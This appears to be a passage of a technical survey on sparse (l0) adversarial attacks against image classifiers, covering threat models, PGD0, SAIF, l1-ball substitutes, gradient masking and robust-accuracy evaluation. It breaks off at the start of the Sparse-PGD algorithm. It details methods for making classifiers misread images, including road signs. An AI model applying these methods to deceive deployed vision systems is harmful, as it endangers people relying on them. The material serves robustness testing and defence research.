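# Sparse adversarial attacks: combining gradient and black-box methods to test and train robust models

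## Sparse perturbations and how robustness to them is measured

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it, although a person would still recognise it easily. Researchers have studied such examples mostly on image classifiers, neural networks that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Most of that work concerns faint changes spread over the whole picture. A sparse attack instead changes only a handful of pixels, each by any amount. The altered pixels are often easy to see, but the content of the picture is still recognisable.

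In some fields, an attacker can change only a limited number of input features. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2022) gives malware detection and text processing as examples. For images, the usual motivation is attacks on physical objects. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), black and white stickers on a real stop sign made one road-sign classifier report the attackers' chosen wrong sign in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving vehicle. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) replied that such signs did not fool the object detectors of the day, which have to find a sign in a scene as well as name it.

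Pixels can also be corrupted by accident. Ceccarelli and Secci (2020), in *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, list dead pixels, which leave black specks in the image, among the ways a vehicle camera can fail. They expect that software can often cope with a single dead pixel, but warn that a single deliberately changed pixel may still defeat it. Research on sparse attacks deals with the deliberate case, in which an adversary picks the most damaging pixels and sets them to the most damaging values.

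### The classifier, the attacker and the l0 limit

Write an image as $x$, a grid of $h \times w$ pixels with $c$ colour channels, every value lying between 0 and 1. A classifier $f$ turns $x$ into $K$ scores, one per class, and predicts the class with the highest score. If $y$ is the correct class, a sparse attacker looks for a perturbation $\delta$, an array of the same shape as $x$, such that

$$\arg\max_{r} f_r(x+\delta) \neq y, \qquad 0 \le x+\delta \le 1, \qquad \|\delta\|_0 \le k.$$

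The first condition requires the model to misclassify the altered image. In a targeted attack, it instead requires the model to predict one particular wrong class. The second condition keeps the result a valid image. The third, the l0 limit, allows at most $k$ non-zero entries in $\delta$, where the l0 norm $\|\delta\|_0$ is the number of such entries and $k$ is the sparsity budget. No other condition limits the size of a change, so a chosen pixel may go from black to white.

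Despite its name the l0 norm is not a proper norm. Doubling every entry of a vector doubles any true norm and leaves the l0 count where it was. The better-studied limits do use true norms, and each caps a different quantity. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, give the budgets that researchers commonly use on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes:

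| Limit | What it caps | Common CIFAR-10 budget |
|---|---|---|
| l0 | number of changed values | 360 |
| l1 | sum of the absolute changes | 24 |
| l2 | Euclidean length of the change | 0.5 |
| l-infinity | largest change to any one value | 8/255 |

A perturbation in one of these sets can lie far outside another. Turning a single pixel from black to white changes three channel values by 1 each, so the perturbation's l0 count and l1 norm are both 3, far below their budgets. Its l2 norm is about 1.73, more than three times the l2 budget, and its l-infinity norm is 1, about 32 times the l-infinity budget. Conversely, an l-infinity attacker may slightly change every value in the image, which exceeds the l0 limit many times over.

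Robustness to one kind of change therefore need not carry over to another. In *Sparse-PGD*, Zhong and Liu (2024) attacked four published models trained against l-infinity perturbations of 8/255. These models correctly classified 84.6% to 92.4% of the CIFAR-10 test images before the attack, but 5.3% to 6.7% under the strongest combination of sparse attacks compared, which could change 20 pixels per image. Two models trained against l1 perturbations, the nearest convex substitute for sparse ones, classified about 17% correctly under the same attacks.

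### Pixels or features

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels, or 1,024 in total. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the model receives 3,072 numbers, called features. An attacker's budget can limit the number of changed pixels or changed features. Pixel sparsity counts a pixel once, however many of its channels change, while feature sparsity counts each changed channel value separately. Zhong and Liu count pixels, which they consider more meaningful for images, and their training budget of 120 pixels equals the 360 features in the table above.

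The conversion works in only one direction. An attacker who may change 120 pixels can change at most 360 features, but an attacker who may change any 360 features is stronger because they can spread the changes over 360 different pixels. By the same reasoning, a budget of $k$ features is weaker than a budget of $k$ pixels. Croce and colleagues call the two threat models "not directly comparable". They ran one attack with a budget of 24 on a CIFAR-10 model trained against l1 perturbations. The model misclassified 81.0% of the images when the budget counted pixels and 38.3% when it counted features. A reader who saw these two numbers in different papers, each labelled "l0, k = 24", could easily credit the difference to a better defence.

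### Searching the allowed set

Attack and defence share one objective. Let $S_k(x)$ stand for the set of all perturbations that satisfy the l0 limit and keep $x+\delta$ a valid image. Adversarial training, the usual defence, tries to solve

$$\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \; \max_{\delta_i \in S_k(x_i)} \mathcal{L}(\theta,\, x_i+\delta_i).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $N$ is the number of training images, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, which grows as the model gives less probability to the correct class. In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the allowed perturbation that raises the loss of a fixed model most. In the outer minimization, the defender adjusts the parameters to keep the loss low even under this worst perturbation.

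For the inner problem the standard tool is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which repeats one update:

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_{S}\big(\delta + \alpha \cdot s(\nabla_{\delta}\mathcal{L}(\theta, x+\delta))\big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_{\delta}\mathcal{L}$ gives the rate at which the loss rises as each input value increases. The function $s$ converts the gradient into a step direction, and $\alpha$ is the step size. Under an l-infinity limit, $s$ keeps only the signs of the gradient, so every value moves by the same amount. The projection $\Pi_S$ then replaces the result with the nearest point in the allowed set $S$. For l-infinity, this means clipping each value separately.

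PGD estimates robustness accurately under l-infinity and l2 limits, as Croce and colleagues note, but not under the l0 limit. One reason is that the l-infinity and l2 sets are convex, meaning that every point on the straight line between two allowed perturbations is also allowed, while the l0 set is not. For example, with a budget of 20 pixels, two allowed perturbations could each change 20 pixels and have none in common. The perturbation halfway between them would then change 40 pixels, twice the budget. The l0 set consists of many flat pieces, one for each choice of pixels, and pieces with no pixel in common touch only at the point where nothing has changed. A small step followed by a projection tends to land back on the piece it came from.

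An attacker can choose 20 of 1,024 pixels in about $5 \times 10^{41}$ ways. Even if each colour channel can only be 0 or 1, each pixel has eight possible colours, which gives about $10^{18}$ combinations for every set of locations. For ImageNet photographs at the usual 224 by 224 pixels and a budget of 50 pixels, there are around $10^{170}$ possible sets of locations.

The gradient is also a poor guide for a jump this large, because it describes the loss only near the current image. That is enough when each value may move by 8/255, but much less so when a pixel may cross its whole range. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) bounds the error in using the gradient to predict how far one full pixel change will lower the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the others. The prediction can be off by up to $\lambda C/2$, where $C$ is the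 number of colour channels and $\lambda$ measures how quickly the gradient varies over the pixel's range. Taking smaller steps does not help, because the pixel change is large by design. On nine publicly available robust CIFAR-10 models, the correlation between the predicted and the actual change from adding a pixel was only 0.10 to 0.28.

The problem is also hard when the limit on the perturbation is convex. Zhong and Liu cite a proof that solving the min-max objective for neural networks is at least NP-complete, so no efficient exact method exists unless P = NP. Every practical attack therefore returns the best perturbation it finds, which may not be the best possible.

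### Robust accuracy as an upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly after an attack. Low robust accuracy can result from a weak model or a strong attack, so models must be compared under the same attack and budget. Changing the budget alone can have a large effect. One of the l-infinity models in Zhong and Liu's tests had a robust accuracy of 25.0% under a budget of 10 pixels, 13.0% under 15 and 6.7% under 20.

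What anyone would like to know is the true robust accuracy, the share of images for which no allowed perturbation at all changes the answer. An attack $A$ tries one perturbation $\delta_A(x)$ per image, or some thousands of them, and reports the best. Since every perturbation it tries belongs to $S_k(x)$,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{correct for every } \delta \in S_k(x_i)\big] \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{correct for } \delta_A(x_i)\big],$$

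where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The left side is the true value and the right side is the measured one. A successful attack settles the matter for its image, because the adversarial example exists and anyone can check it. A failed attack proves nothing, as a better search might have succeeded. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the truth, and only a mathematical certificate can bound the truth from below.

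The bound can be loose, as it was for one CIFAR-10 model that Zhong and Liu trained on sparse adversarial examples. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* evaluates this model with several attacks on the same 2,000 images, giving each attack a budget of 20 pixels and 10,000 steps. Two versions of Sparse-PGD, a gradient attack, left 84.0% and 80.5% of the images correctly classified. Sparse-RS, a random search that uses no gradients, left 61.4%. Sparse-AutoAttack, which counts an image as broken if any of these three attacks breaks it, left 61.3%, and a newer attack that draws its proposals from the gradient left 58.0%.

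The 58.0% figure was still too high, because the newer attack missed 33 images that Sparse-AutoAttack had broken, although it broke 100 that Sparse-AutoAttack had missed. Combining the two attacks lowered robust accuracy to 56.3%. On another model, trained against l-infinity perturbations, robust accuracy was 7.6% under Sparse-AutoAttack, 5.0% under the newer attack and 4.2% under both combined. Adding an attack can only lower robust accuracy or leave it unchanged, and each drop means that the earlier figure overstated the model's robustness.

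### Access to the model, and gradient masking

The random search beat the better gradient attack by about 19 points, which needs explaining because the gradient attack had more information. A white-box attacker can read the model's parameters and compute gradients through it, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs. In the setting that Croce and colleagues study, the outputs are the scores for all classes. A stricter version reveals only the predicted label, and a looser one gives the attacker a similar model to practise on. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so the best white-box attack on a given model should never be weaker than the best black-box attack.

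When a black-box attack is stronger than a gradient attack, the likely cause is gradient masking, in which adversarial examples exist but the model's gradients mislead the attack. Such a model looks robust when tested only with gradient attacks. Zhong and Liu found that this pattern is common with sparse attacks and depends on how the model was trained. Random search was the stronger attack on models trained against l-infinity or l0 perturbations, and the gradient attack was stronger on l1 and l2 models. One l2 model still classified 10.5% of the images correctly under Sparse-RS, the random search, and 5.8% under the better version of Sparse-PGD, the gradient attack.

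Zhong and Liu attribute the masking to the non-convex set, because the projection often pushes the update far from the direction of the gradient. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* attributes it instead to moving to each new perturbation whether or not it is an improvement. The evidence for this second explanation is more direct. On the model with the 19-point gap, the gradient's predictions correlated negatively with the real effect of adding a pixel, yet the newer attack, which uses those gradients, was still the strongest single attack. When the experimenters made it accept every candidate, as Sparse-PGD does, the share of images it failed to break rose from 58.0% to 87.2%.

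## Earlier gradient attacks and why they get stuck

The earliest gradient-based sparse attacks looked for an adversarial example with as few changed pixels as possible, adding or removing pixels step by step. Later attacks instead fixed a budget of $k$ pixels in advance and adapted projected gradient descent to it. Other attacks replaced the l0 limit with the convex l1 limit, which gradient methods handle more easily.

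### Adding and removing pixels greedily

Papernot and co-authors published the Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack (JSMA) in 2016. This targeted attack uses gradients to score each pixel's saliency, meaning how strongly the pixel affects the model's output. It changes the most salient pixels first and adds more until the model predicts the chosen wrong class. Carlini and Wagner's 2017 l0 attack instead starts from a perturbation that already fools the model and then reduces the number of changed pixels. It ranks pixels by multiplying each pixel's gradient by the change made to that pixel, which gives a first-order estimate of how much the change contributes.

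Both methods are greedy, so a poor early choice can affect every later one. Croce and Hein (2019) point out this weakness of iterative schemes in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*. A pixel that looks best on its own may add little once others have changed, and two pixels that look weak separately may together change the classifier's prediction.

Croce and Hein attacked a small CIFAR-10 network on the first 1,000 test images. JSMA changed a median of 47 pixels per image, and Carlini and Wagner's attack changed a median of 11. Croce and Hein's new black-box attack, CornerSearch, needed a median of only 2. It tries every single-pixel change to an extreme colour, then combines the most promising ones at random. CornerSearch was limited to 50 pixels and failed on 0.4% of the images, far too few to explain the gap. A tester using only JSMA would have concluded that a typical image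 could withstand dozens of changed pixels.

Running time was another obstacle. Carlini and Wagner's attack took 283 seconds per CIFAR-10 image in these tests. *SAIF* (Imtiaz, Kohler and colleagues, 2022) reports that JSMA is also slow and does not scale to larger images.

### PGD0 and its projection

Croce and Hein also adapted PGD to the l0 limit and called the result PGD0. Let $x$ be the original image and $x^{(t)}$ the attacked image after $t$ iterations. Each iteration first takes a gradient step,

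$$u = x^{(t)} + \eta\,\frac{\nabla \mathcal{L}(x^{(t)})}{\|\nabla \mathcal{L}(x^{(t)})\|_1}.$$

Dividing by the l1 norm of the gradient makes the absolute changes over all pixels and channels add up to the step size $\eta$. The result $u$ usually differs from $x$ in every pixel, so the attack projects it onto the nearest valid image that differs from $x$ in at most $k$ pixels.

Although the allowed set is not convex, this projection has an exact solution, because each pixel contributes separately to the squared distance. For pixel $i$ and colour channel $j$, PGD0 first clips the value to the valid range:

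$$z^*_{ij} = \max\{0, \min\{u_{ij}, 1\}\}.$$

It then computes how much distance it saves by keeping pixel $i$ at its clipped value instead of restoring the original one:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{j=1}^{3}(u_{ij}-x_{ij})^2 - \sum_{j=1}^{3}(u_{ij}-z^*_{ij})^2.$$

The $k$ pixels with the largest $\phi_i$ keep their clipped values, and all the others return to their values in $x$. If fewer than $k$ pixels have a positive $\phi_i$, PGD0 changes only those. The attacker can also cap every change at $\varepsilon$ by replacing the limits 0 and 1 with $\max\{0, x_{ij}-\varepsilon\}$ and $\min\{1, x_{ij}+\varepsilon\}$.

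For a pixel that stays within the valid range, $z^*$ equals $u$, and $\phi_i$ is the squared size of the pixel's total change. The projection therefore ranks pixels by how much they differ from the original image. A pixel that changed a lot in earlier iterations ranks high even if its change no longer helps the attack. To outrank it, a pixel that hasn't yet changed must change by a larger amount in a single step.

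For example, suppose a grey-scale image has five pixels, all originally 0, and the attack has a budget of two changed pixels. It has already raised pixels 1 and 2 to 1, so the current image is (1, 1, 0, 0, 0). If the normalised gradient is now (0, 0, 0.4, 0, 0.6), brightening pixel 5 would raise the loss fastest, followed by pixel 3, and pixels 1 and 2 no longer matter.

| Step size $\eta$ | After the gradient step | After the projection |
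|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1, 1, 0.2, 0, 0.3) | (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) |
| 2 | (1, 1, 0.8, 0, 1.2) | (1, 0, 0, 0, 1) or (0, 1, 0, 0, 1) |
| 10 | (1, 1, 4, 0, 6) | (0, 0, 1, 0, 1) |

With a step size of 0.5, pixel 5 gains 0.3 and the projection removes the gain. The image is then the same as before, so the next iteration computes the same gradient, takes the same step and removes the gain again. PGD0 doesn't store what the projection removed, so the gains on pixel 5 never accumulate and the chosen pixels never change.

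With a step size of 10, by contrast, the latest gradient alone chooses both pixels and pushes them to their limit, because the earlier changes of size 1 are small beside the new steps of 4 and 6. The next gradient is computed on a very different image and may select another pair. The attack then jumps between sets of pixels without building on any of them, and it relies on the gradient over large distances, where it predicts poorly.

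Any step size between about 1.7 and 2.5 would replace exactly one pixel here. But that range depends on how unevenly the gradient is spread, which differs between images and iterations, while PGD0 fixes $\eta$ in advance. Zhong and Liu used $\eta = 120000/255$, or about 471, in their tests. This is an average step of 0.15 for each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, so a value's gradient must be about six and a half times the average for the value to cross its whole range in one iteration.

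In the first tests of PGD0, Croce and Hein ran it with 20 iterations and 10 random restarts. On CIFAR-10 it came close to CornerSearch and was stronger than SparseFool, an attack based on the l1 norm. It took 0.19 seconds per image at a single budget, compared with 3.6 seconds for CornerSearch. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, it was the strongest attack at budgets of four pixels or more. It was the weakest of the three on larger photographs. With a budget of 100 out of 50,176 pixels, PGD0 broke 39.3% of the images, SparseFool 49.4% and CornerSearch 64.0%. This comparison used fewer than 100 images.

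PGD0 also needs $k$ in advance. *Sparse and Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via a Homotopy Algorithm* (2021) argues that presetting the number of pixels is inflexible and may lead to unnecessary changes. This is a drawback when searching for the smallest perturbation. It matters much less when measuring robust accuracy at a stated budget, although the tester must rerun the attack for each budget.

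Zhong and Liu later gave PGD0 much more computation, raising the iterations from 20 to 300, using 5 restarts, and adding targeted attacks on the nine most likely wrong classes. Even so, on the four CIFAR-10 models trained against l-infinity perturbations, 21.4% to 29.3% of the images survived PGD0 with a budget of 20 pixels. That is three to five times as many as survived Sparse-AutoAttack. Zhong and Liu conclude that PGD0 is very likely to get trapped in local maxima, where no small change to the perturbation raises the loss. This weakness also misleads defenders who train on PGD0's examples, because their models resist PGD0 but fail against stronger attacks.

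### Mask and magnitude: SAIF

The projection causes trouble because the size of a pixel's change decides both its colour and whether the pixel stays in the perturbation. An alternative is to write the perturbation as a product $\delta = s \odot p$, where the mask $s$ marks the values to change, the magnitude $p$ holds the size of each change, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. An earlier attack, SAPF (Fan et al., 2020), optimised a binary mask and continuous magnitudes together as a mixed-integer problem. In Imtiaz and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, SAPF failed at every budget they tried.

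Their own attack, the Sparse Adversarial and Imperceptible Attack Framework (SAIF), relaxes the mask so that its entries can take any value between 0 and 1. Its untargeted form solves

$$\max_{s,\,p}\; \mathcal{L}(\theta,\, x+s\odot p) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|s\|_1 \le k,\;\; s\in[0,1]^{h\times w\times c},\;\; \|p\|_\infty \le \varepsilon.$$

Both allowed sets are now convex, and SAIF moves through them with the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, an optimisation method that needs no projection. Each iteration has three steps:

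1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to $s$ and with respect to $p$.
2. Find the corner of each allowed set that the gradient favours most. For the mask, this corner has a 1 at each of the $k$ entries with the largest positive gradients and a 0 everywhere else. For the magnitude, it sets every entry to $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ according to the sign of its gradient.
3. Move $s$ and $p$ a fraction $\eta_t$ of the way from their current values to these corners.

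Because the sets are convex, such a move never leaves them, so every iterate satisfies the relaxed limits. Imtiaz and colleagues chose the method because it avoids projection, which they believe pushes solutions to the boundary of the allowed set and makes them worse.

The fraction is $\eta_t = 1/(2^{r_t}\sqrt{t+1})$, where $r_t$ is a whole number that SAIF increases until the step improves the objective. If $r_t$ stays at 0, the fraction falls from 0.71 at the first iteration to 0.22 at the twentieth and 0.10 at the hundredth. Each increase in $r_t$ halves the fraction permanently, since $r_t$ never decreases. SAIF therefore takes its largest steps at the start, when it has the least information about the model, and may have little ability to revise them later. Because a neural network's loss is not convex, Frank-Wolfe theory guarantees convergence only to a local solution.

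In the five-pixel example, suppose SAIF's mask is (1, 1, 0, 0, 0), the gradient favours pixels 3 and 5, and the fraction is 0.2. The new mask is (0.8, 0.8, 0.2, 0, 0.2). Unlike PGD0, SAIF keeps the small move towards pixel 5 and can build on it. The entries still add up to 2, as the l1 limit requires, but four of them are now non-zero. An attacker who may change only two pixels has to cut this mask down, and the loss that SAIF computed for the fractional mask no longer applies.

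An attack that uses the product form can also get stuck. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to $p_5$ is the gradient with respect to $\delta_5$ multiplied by $s_5$, and the gradient with respect to $s_5$ is the same quantity multiplied by $p_5$. If pixel 5 is outside the mask, then $s_5 = 0$, so the gradient with respect to $p_5$ is zero and gives no information about which colour pixel 5 should have. If $p_5$ is zero or has the wrong sign, the gradient with respect to $s_5$ is zero or negative and does not favour adding pixel 5 to the mask. Zhong and Liu found that updating the two parts separately, with no other change, made PGD0 weaker, raising robust accuracy from 49.4% to 58.0% on one l1-trained CIFAR-10 model. Their own attack, Sparse-PGD, keeps the split but updates the mask through a separate continuous variable.

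Imtiaz and colleagues tested SAIF on ordinarily trained ImageNet models, using 5,000 validation images of 299 by 299 pixels and a random target class for each. Their $k$ counts channel values, of which each image has 268,203. With $k = 100$ and no effective limit on magnitude, SAIF forced the target class on 56.0% of the images for Inception-v3 and 80.1% for ResNet-50. GreedyFool, which generates a perturbation and then greedily removes parts of it, succeeded on less than 1% for both networks, and the homotopy attack succeeded on none.

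The margin over these rivals is probably overstated. GreedyFool normally counts pixels, so a budget counted in channel values penalises it if it changes all three channels of a pixel. The homotopy attack reached 100% success on Inception-v3 at larger budgets but 0% on ResNet-50 at every budget, which looks more like a failed run than a weak attack. On Inception-v3 with $k=100$, it succeeded on 9.0% of the images when each change was limited to 100 out of 255, but on none when the full range was allowed. The full range includes every change allowed under the limit, so a working attack should do at least as well with it.

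SAIF's advantage disappeared on models trained to resist attacks. Zhong and Liu ran it for 300 iterations instead of the original 100, in untargeted and targeted versions. The table gives the robust accuracy they measured on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 20 pixels, as a range where they tested several models.

| Training of the attacked models | PGD0 | SAIF | Sparse-AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (1 model) | 0.4% | 3.2% | 0.0% |
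| Against l-infinity (4 models) | 21.4–29.3% | 38.5–42.7% | 5.3–6.7% |
| Against l2 (4 models) | 17.2–31.8% | 48.0–59.6% | 4.9–14.1% |
| Against l1 (2 models) | 37.1–39.8% | 50.0–55.6% | 16.8–16.9% |

SAIF was weaker than PGD0 on all eleven models. With the smaller budget of 10 pixels, it left 31.8% of images correctly classified even when the model had no special training, compared with 11.5% for PGD0 and 0.5% for Sparse-AutoAttack.

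SAIF outperformed Sparse-PGD in one of Zhong and Liu's experiments, although they write that Sparse-PGD always performs best among white-box attacks. They trained a model on sparse adversarial examples from ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and tested it on 500 images with a budget of 200 pixels. SAIF left 69.0% of the images correctly classified, while the two versions of Sparse-PGD left about 78%. SAIF evidently finds perturbations on some models that other gradient attacks miss, so its poor average on CIFAR-10 doesn't justify discarding it everywhere.

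### The l1 ball as a substitute

SAIF limits the l1 norm of its mask because the l0 limit is hard to optimise over. Other attacks drop the l0 limit entirely and bound the l1 norm of the perturbation itself. The substitution has a geometric justification. If an attacker may change $k$ values, each by at most 1, the absolute changes add up to at most $k$. The l1 ball of radius $k$, which holds all perturbations with an l1 norm of at most $k$, therefore contains every such perturbation. Combined with the limit of 1 per value, it is also the smallest convex set that contains them all:

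$$\text{conv}\{\delta : \|\delta\|_0 \le k,\ \|\delta\|_\infty \le 1\} = \{\delta : \|\delta\|_1 \le k,\ \|\delta\|_\infty \le 1\}.$$

We can also expect sparse solutions because a linear function over the l1 ball is largest at a corner, and each corner is a perturbation that changes a single value. If the loss were linear, the best attack would use its budget on the value with the largest gradient until that value reached 0 or 1, then move to the next.

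The l1 ball is convex, so an attack that projects onto it avoids the obstacle that stops PGD0. The projection subtracts the same amount from the absolute value of every change and sets any change smaller than that amount to zero. In the five-pixel example, the small gradient step led to (1, 1, 0.2, 0, 0.3), whose absolute values add up to 2.5. For an l1 budget of 2, the projection subtracts 0.125 from each non-zero entry, which gives (0.875, 0.875, 0.075, 0, 0.175). Pixel 5 keeps part of its gain and can grow in the next iteration. However, four pixels have now changed, and an l0 budget of 2 allows only two.

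Several attacks use this geometry:

- SparseFool, which Modas and co-authors published in 2019, extends DeepFool, an attack that moves towards the nearest decision boundary. It is often listed among l0 attacks, but Croce and Hein point out that it measures distance with the l1 norm to avoid the combinatorial choice of pixels.
- SLIDE (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) is a version of PGD for the l1 ball. In each iteration it updates only a small share of the values, those with the largest gradients.
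- l1-APGD also updates several of the steepest values at a time. *Mind the box* (2021) proves that the projection onto the valid images within the l1 ball can be computed exactly, in time proportional to $d \log d$ for $d$ input values. SLIDE and another earlier attack had used an approximation, which need not return the nearest allowed point.

The l1 limit permits sparse perturbations but does not enforce them. With an l1 budget of 24 on CIFAR-10, an attacker can change 24 channel values from 0 to 1, which affects as few as eight pixels. The attacker can also use the same budget to change every value in the image by 24/3072, or about 2/255. This second perturbation alters all 1,024 pixels and is nearly invisible. Because a neural network's loss is not linear, the best perturbation need not lie near a corner of the allowed set.

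Such dense perturbations also occur in practice. Zhong and Liu cite Jiang and co-authors (2023), who found that AutoAttack-l1, a standard combination of l1 attacks, fools models with non-sparse perturbations that SLIDE does not find. Jiang and co-authors traced the slow and unstable progress of l1 adversarial training to these perturbations.

Running an l1 attack and cutting its result down to $k$ pixels was weaker than PGD0 in Zhong and Liu's tests. They ran SparseFool for up to 3,000 iterations per image, then projected its output onto the l0 budget. With 20 pixels, 17.5% of the images survived on an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 model, against 0.4% for PGD0. On the l-infinity models, 49.4% to 54.5% survived, about twice as many as with PGD0. With no pixel limit, SparseFool had found an adversarial example for every image in Croce and Hein's CIFAR-10 tests, but it changed 16.1 pixels on average,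 so many images needed more than that. The projection removes some of the changed pixels, and the remaining ones often no longer fool the model, since SparseFool never searched for the best set of 20.

### How concentrated l1 perturbations are

Two studies from 2026 measured how sparse the perturbations of l1 attacks are. The first, *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026), kept the l1 budget fixed and capped the change to any single channel value. If l1 attacks work because they make a few large changes, a tight cap should make them fail.

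Shirian and colleagues used l1-APGD, SLIDE and FMN-l1, which searches for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. Each attack ran for 100 steps and enforced the cap by exact projection after every step. They attacked six ordinarily trained models, two each for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The l1 budget was 4 on the CIFAR sets and 20 on ImageNet, and the caps ran from 64/255 down to 2/255. For each of the 18 combinations of attack and model, they looked for the tightest cap at which the attack kept at least 95% of its uncapped success rate.

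In all 18 cases that cap was 32/255 or lower, and in some it was as low as 2/255. At the selected caps, the median attack kept 97.0% of its uncapped success, while the largest change to any value fell by a median of 79.7%. To measure how widely each attack spread its changes, the study used the effective support,

$$S_{\text{eff}}(\delta) = \frac{\|\delta\|_1^2}{\|\delta\|_2^2}.$$

If a perturbation changes $n$ values by the same amount, its effective support is exactly $n$. If a few large changes dominate, its effective support is close to the number of large changes, even if there are many tiny ones. The median effective support rose by 177% under the caps.

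A capped attack might look more spread out only because it uses less of its budget. To rule this out, Shirian and colleagues measured the l1 norm of each successful capped perturbation and reran the uncapped attack on the same image with that norm as its budget. The capped perturbations were still more spread out. For l1-APGD on a CIFAR-10 model, the cap raised the median effective support from 37 to 90 values and lowered the median largest change from 0.31 to 0.06. On an ImageNet model, it raised the effective support from 215 to 1,770 values.

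Most successful l1 attacks on these models therefore did not depend on large changes to a few values. Their success rate is weak evidence of how robust the models are to an attacker who may change 20 pixels by any amount, since the two kinds of attack may succeed for different reasons.

The results also show that l1 attacks can get stuck, even on a convex set. Every perturbation that satisfies a tight cap also satisfies a looser one, so a perfect attack would never do better with a cap. But on an ImageNet vision transformer, l1-APGD succeeded on 63.5% of the images without a cap and on 78.8% with a cap of 32/255, so the uncapped search must have missed many adversarial examples. In a repeated test on 700 images with another ImageNet model, the capped version led by 4.0 percentage points after one run and by 2.0 points after five. Because the uncapped baseline was somewhat weak, the 97% figure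 probably understates how much a cap weakens the best possible attack. The bias is limited on the CIFAR-10 model where Shirian and colleagues checked it, since l1-APGD came within 2.3 points of the full AutoAttack-l1 combination there.

Models trained to resist attacks behaved less uniformly. On two models trained against l-infinity perturbations, one for CIFAR-10 and one for ImageNet, l1-APGD fell below the 95% threshold at every cap tested. These models had learned to withstand small changes, so the attack plausibly needed large ones. SLIDE tolerated a cap of 4/255 on the same ImageNet model, but it had succeeded on only 6.0% of 731 images, or about 44, which is too few for a firm conclusion. l1-APGD tolerated a cap of 32/255 on a model trained against l1 attacks, but its success rate was also low, at under 9%.

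The study also included a control that resembles the SparseFool experiment. Shirian and colleagues took finished perturbations from uncapped attacks on a CIFAR-10 model and clipped them to a cap of 16/255. The success rate was 45 percentage points lower for l1-APGD and 88 points lower for FMN-l1 than when the attacks respected the cap from the start. The final perturbations satisfied the same limits in both cases, but the attacks that respected the cap from the start did better because they could move their budget elsewhere when the cap blocked a change.

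The second study, *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary $\ell_p$ Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (Duhme, Eilers and Jiang, 2026), varied the norm itself. An $\ell_p$ norm with $p$ between 1 and 2 lies between the $\ell_1$ and Euclidean norms, and perturbations are usually expected to become sparser as $p$ approaches 1. Duhme and colleagues attacked nine architectures on four image datasets, varying $p$ in steps of 0.05. For each combination of model, dataset and $p$, they chose the budget that cut accuracy to a third of its normal value, to compare attacks of equal effect.

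They measured sparsity with the Gini index, which economists use for income inequality, and the Hoyer measure, which is 0 when all changes are equal in size and 1 when only one value changes. For $N$ input values and an effective support of $S_{\text{eff}}$, the Hoyer measure equals $(\sqrt{N}-\sqrt{S_{\text{eff}}})/(\sqrt{N}-1)$. The two CIFAR-10 medians from Shirian and colleagues, 37 and 90 values, correspond to about 0.91 and 0.84. By this standard even the capped perturbations are fairly sparse, although they change many more values than a typical l0 budget would allow at full strength.

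Averaged over models and datasets, both measures of sparsity peaked near $p = 1.3$ rather than at 1. On adversarially trained models, this peak was the highest value in the whole range. The choice of algorithm partly explains this. Duhme and colleagues used l1-APGD at $p = 1$ and a Frank-Wolfe attack, which does not work at exactly 1, for every larger $p$. When they counted all non-zero pixels, l1-APGD gave less sparse perturbations on most models than the Frank-Wolfe attack at $p = 1.01$, even though the two norms are almost identical. One sentence in the paper reverses this comparison, contradicting the paper's own measurements. The experiment therefore shows that two attacks with nearly the same limit can differ considerably in how many pixels they change, but not that $p = 1.3$ generally gives sparser perturbations than $p = 1$.

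With $p$ close to 1, attacks on vision transformers changed a large share of all pixels, and attacks on adversarially trained models changed almost the entire image. Many of these changes may be too small to see, and the Gini and Hoyer measures give them little weight, but an l0 limit counts each one in full.

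## How Sparse-PGD chooses pixels and their values separately

Sparse-PGD (sPGD) gives each pixel a continuous score, which carries small gains from one iteration to the next. It then turns the scores into a binary mask that selects exactly $k$ pixels, so every perturbation it tests stays within the pixel limit. PGD0 discards any gain too small to change its set of pixels. SAIF keeps such gains by using a fractional mask, which can exceed the limit.

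Zhong, Huang and Liu presented the attack in *Towards Efficient Training and Evaluation of Robust Models* at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning. Zhong and Liu's journal version, accepted by IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence in November 2025, keeps the same update rules and extends the attack to patches, rows and other shapes.

### The algorithm

Sparse-PGD takes the product form from SAIF and writes the perturbation as $\delta = p \odot m$. The magnitude $p$ has one entry for every channel of every pixel. The mask $m$ has one entry per pixel, either 0 or 1, which applies to all of that pixel's channels, so the budget counts pixels and not features. The attack looks for

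$$\max_{p\in S_p,\; m\in S_m} \mathcal{L}(\theta,\, x+p\odot m),$$

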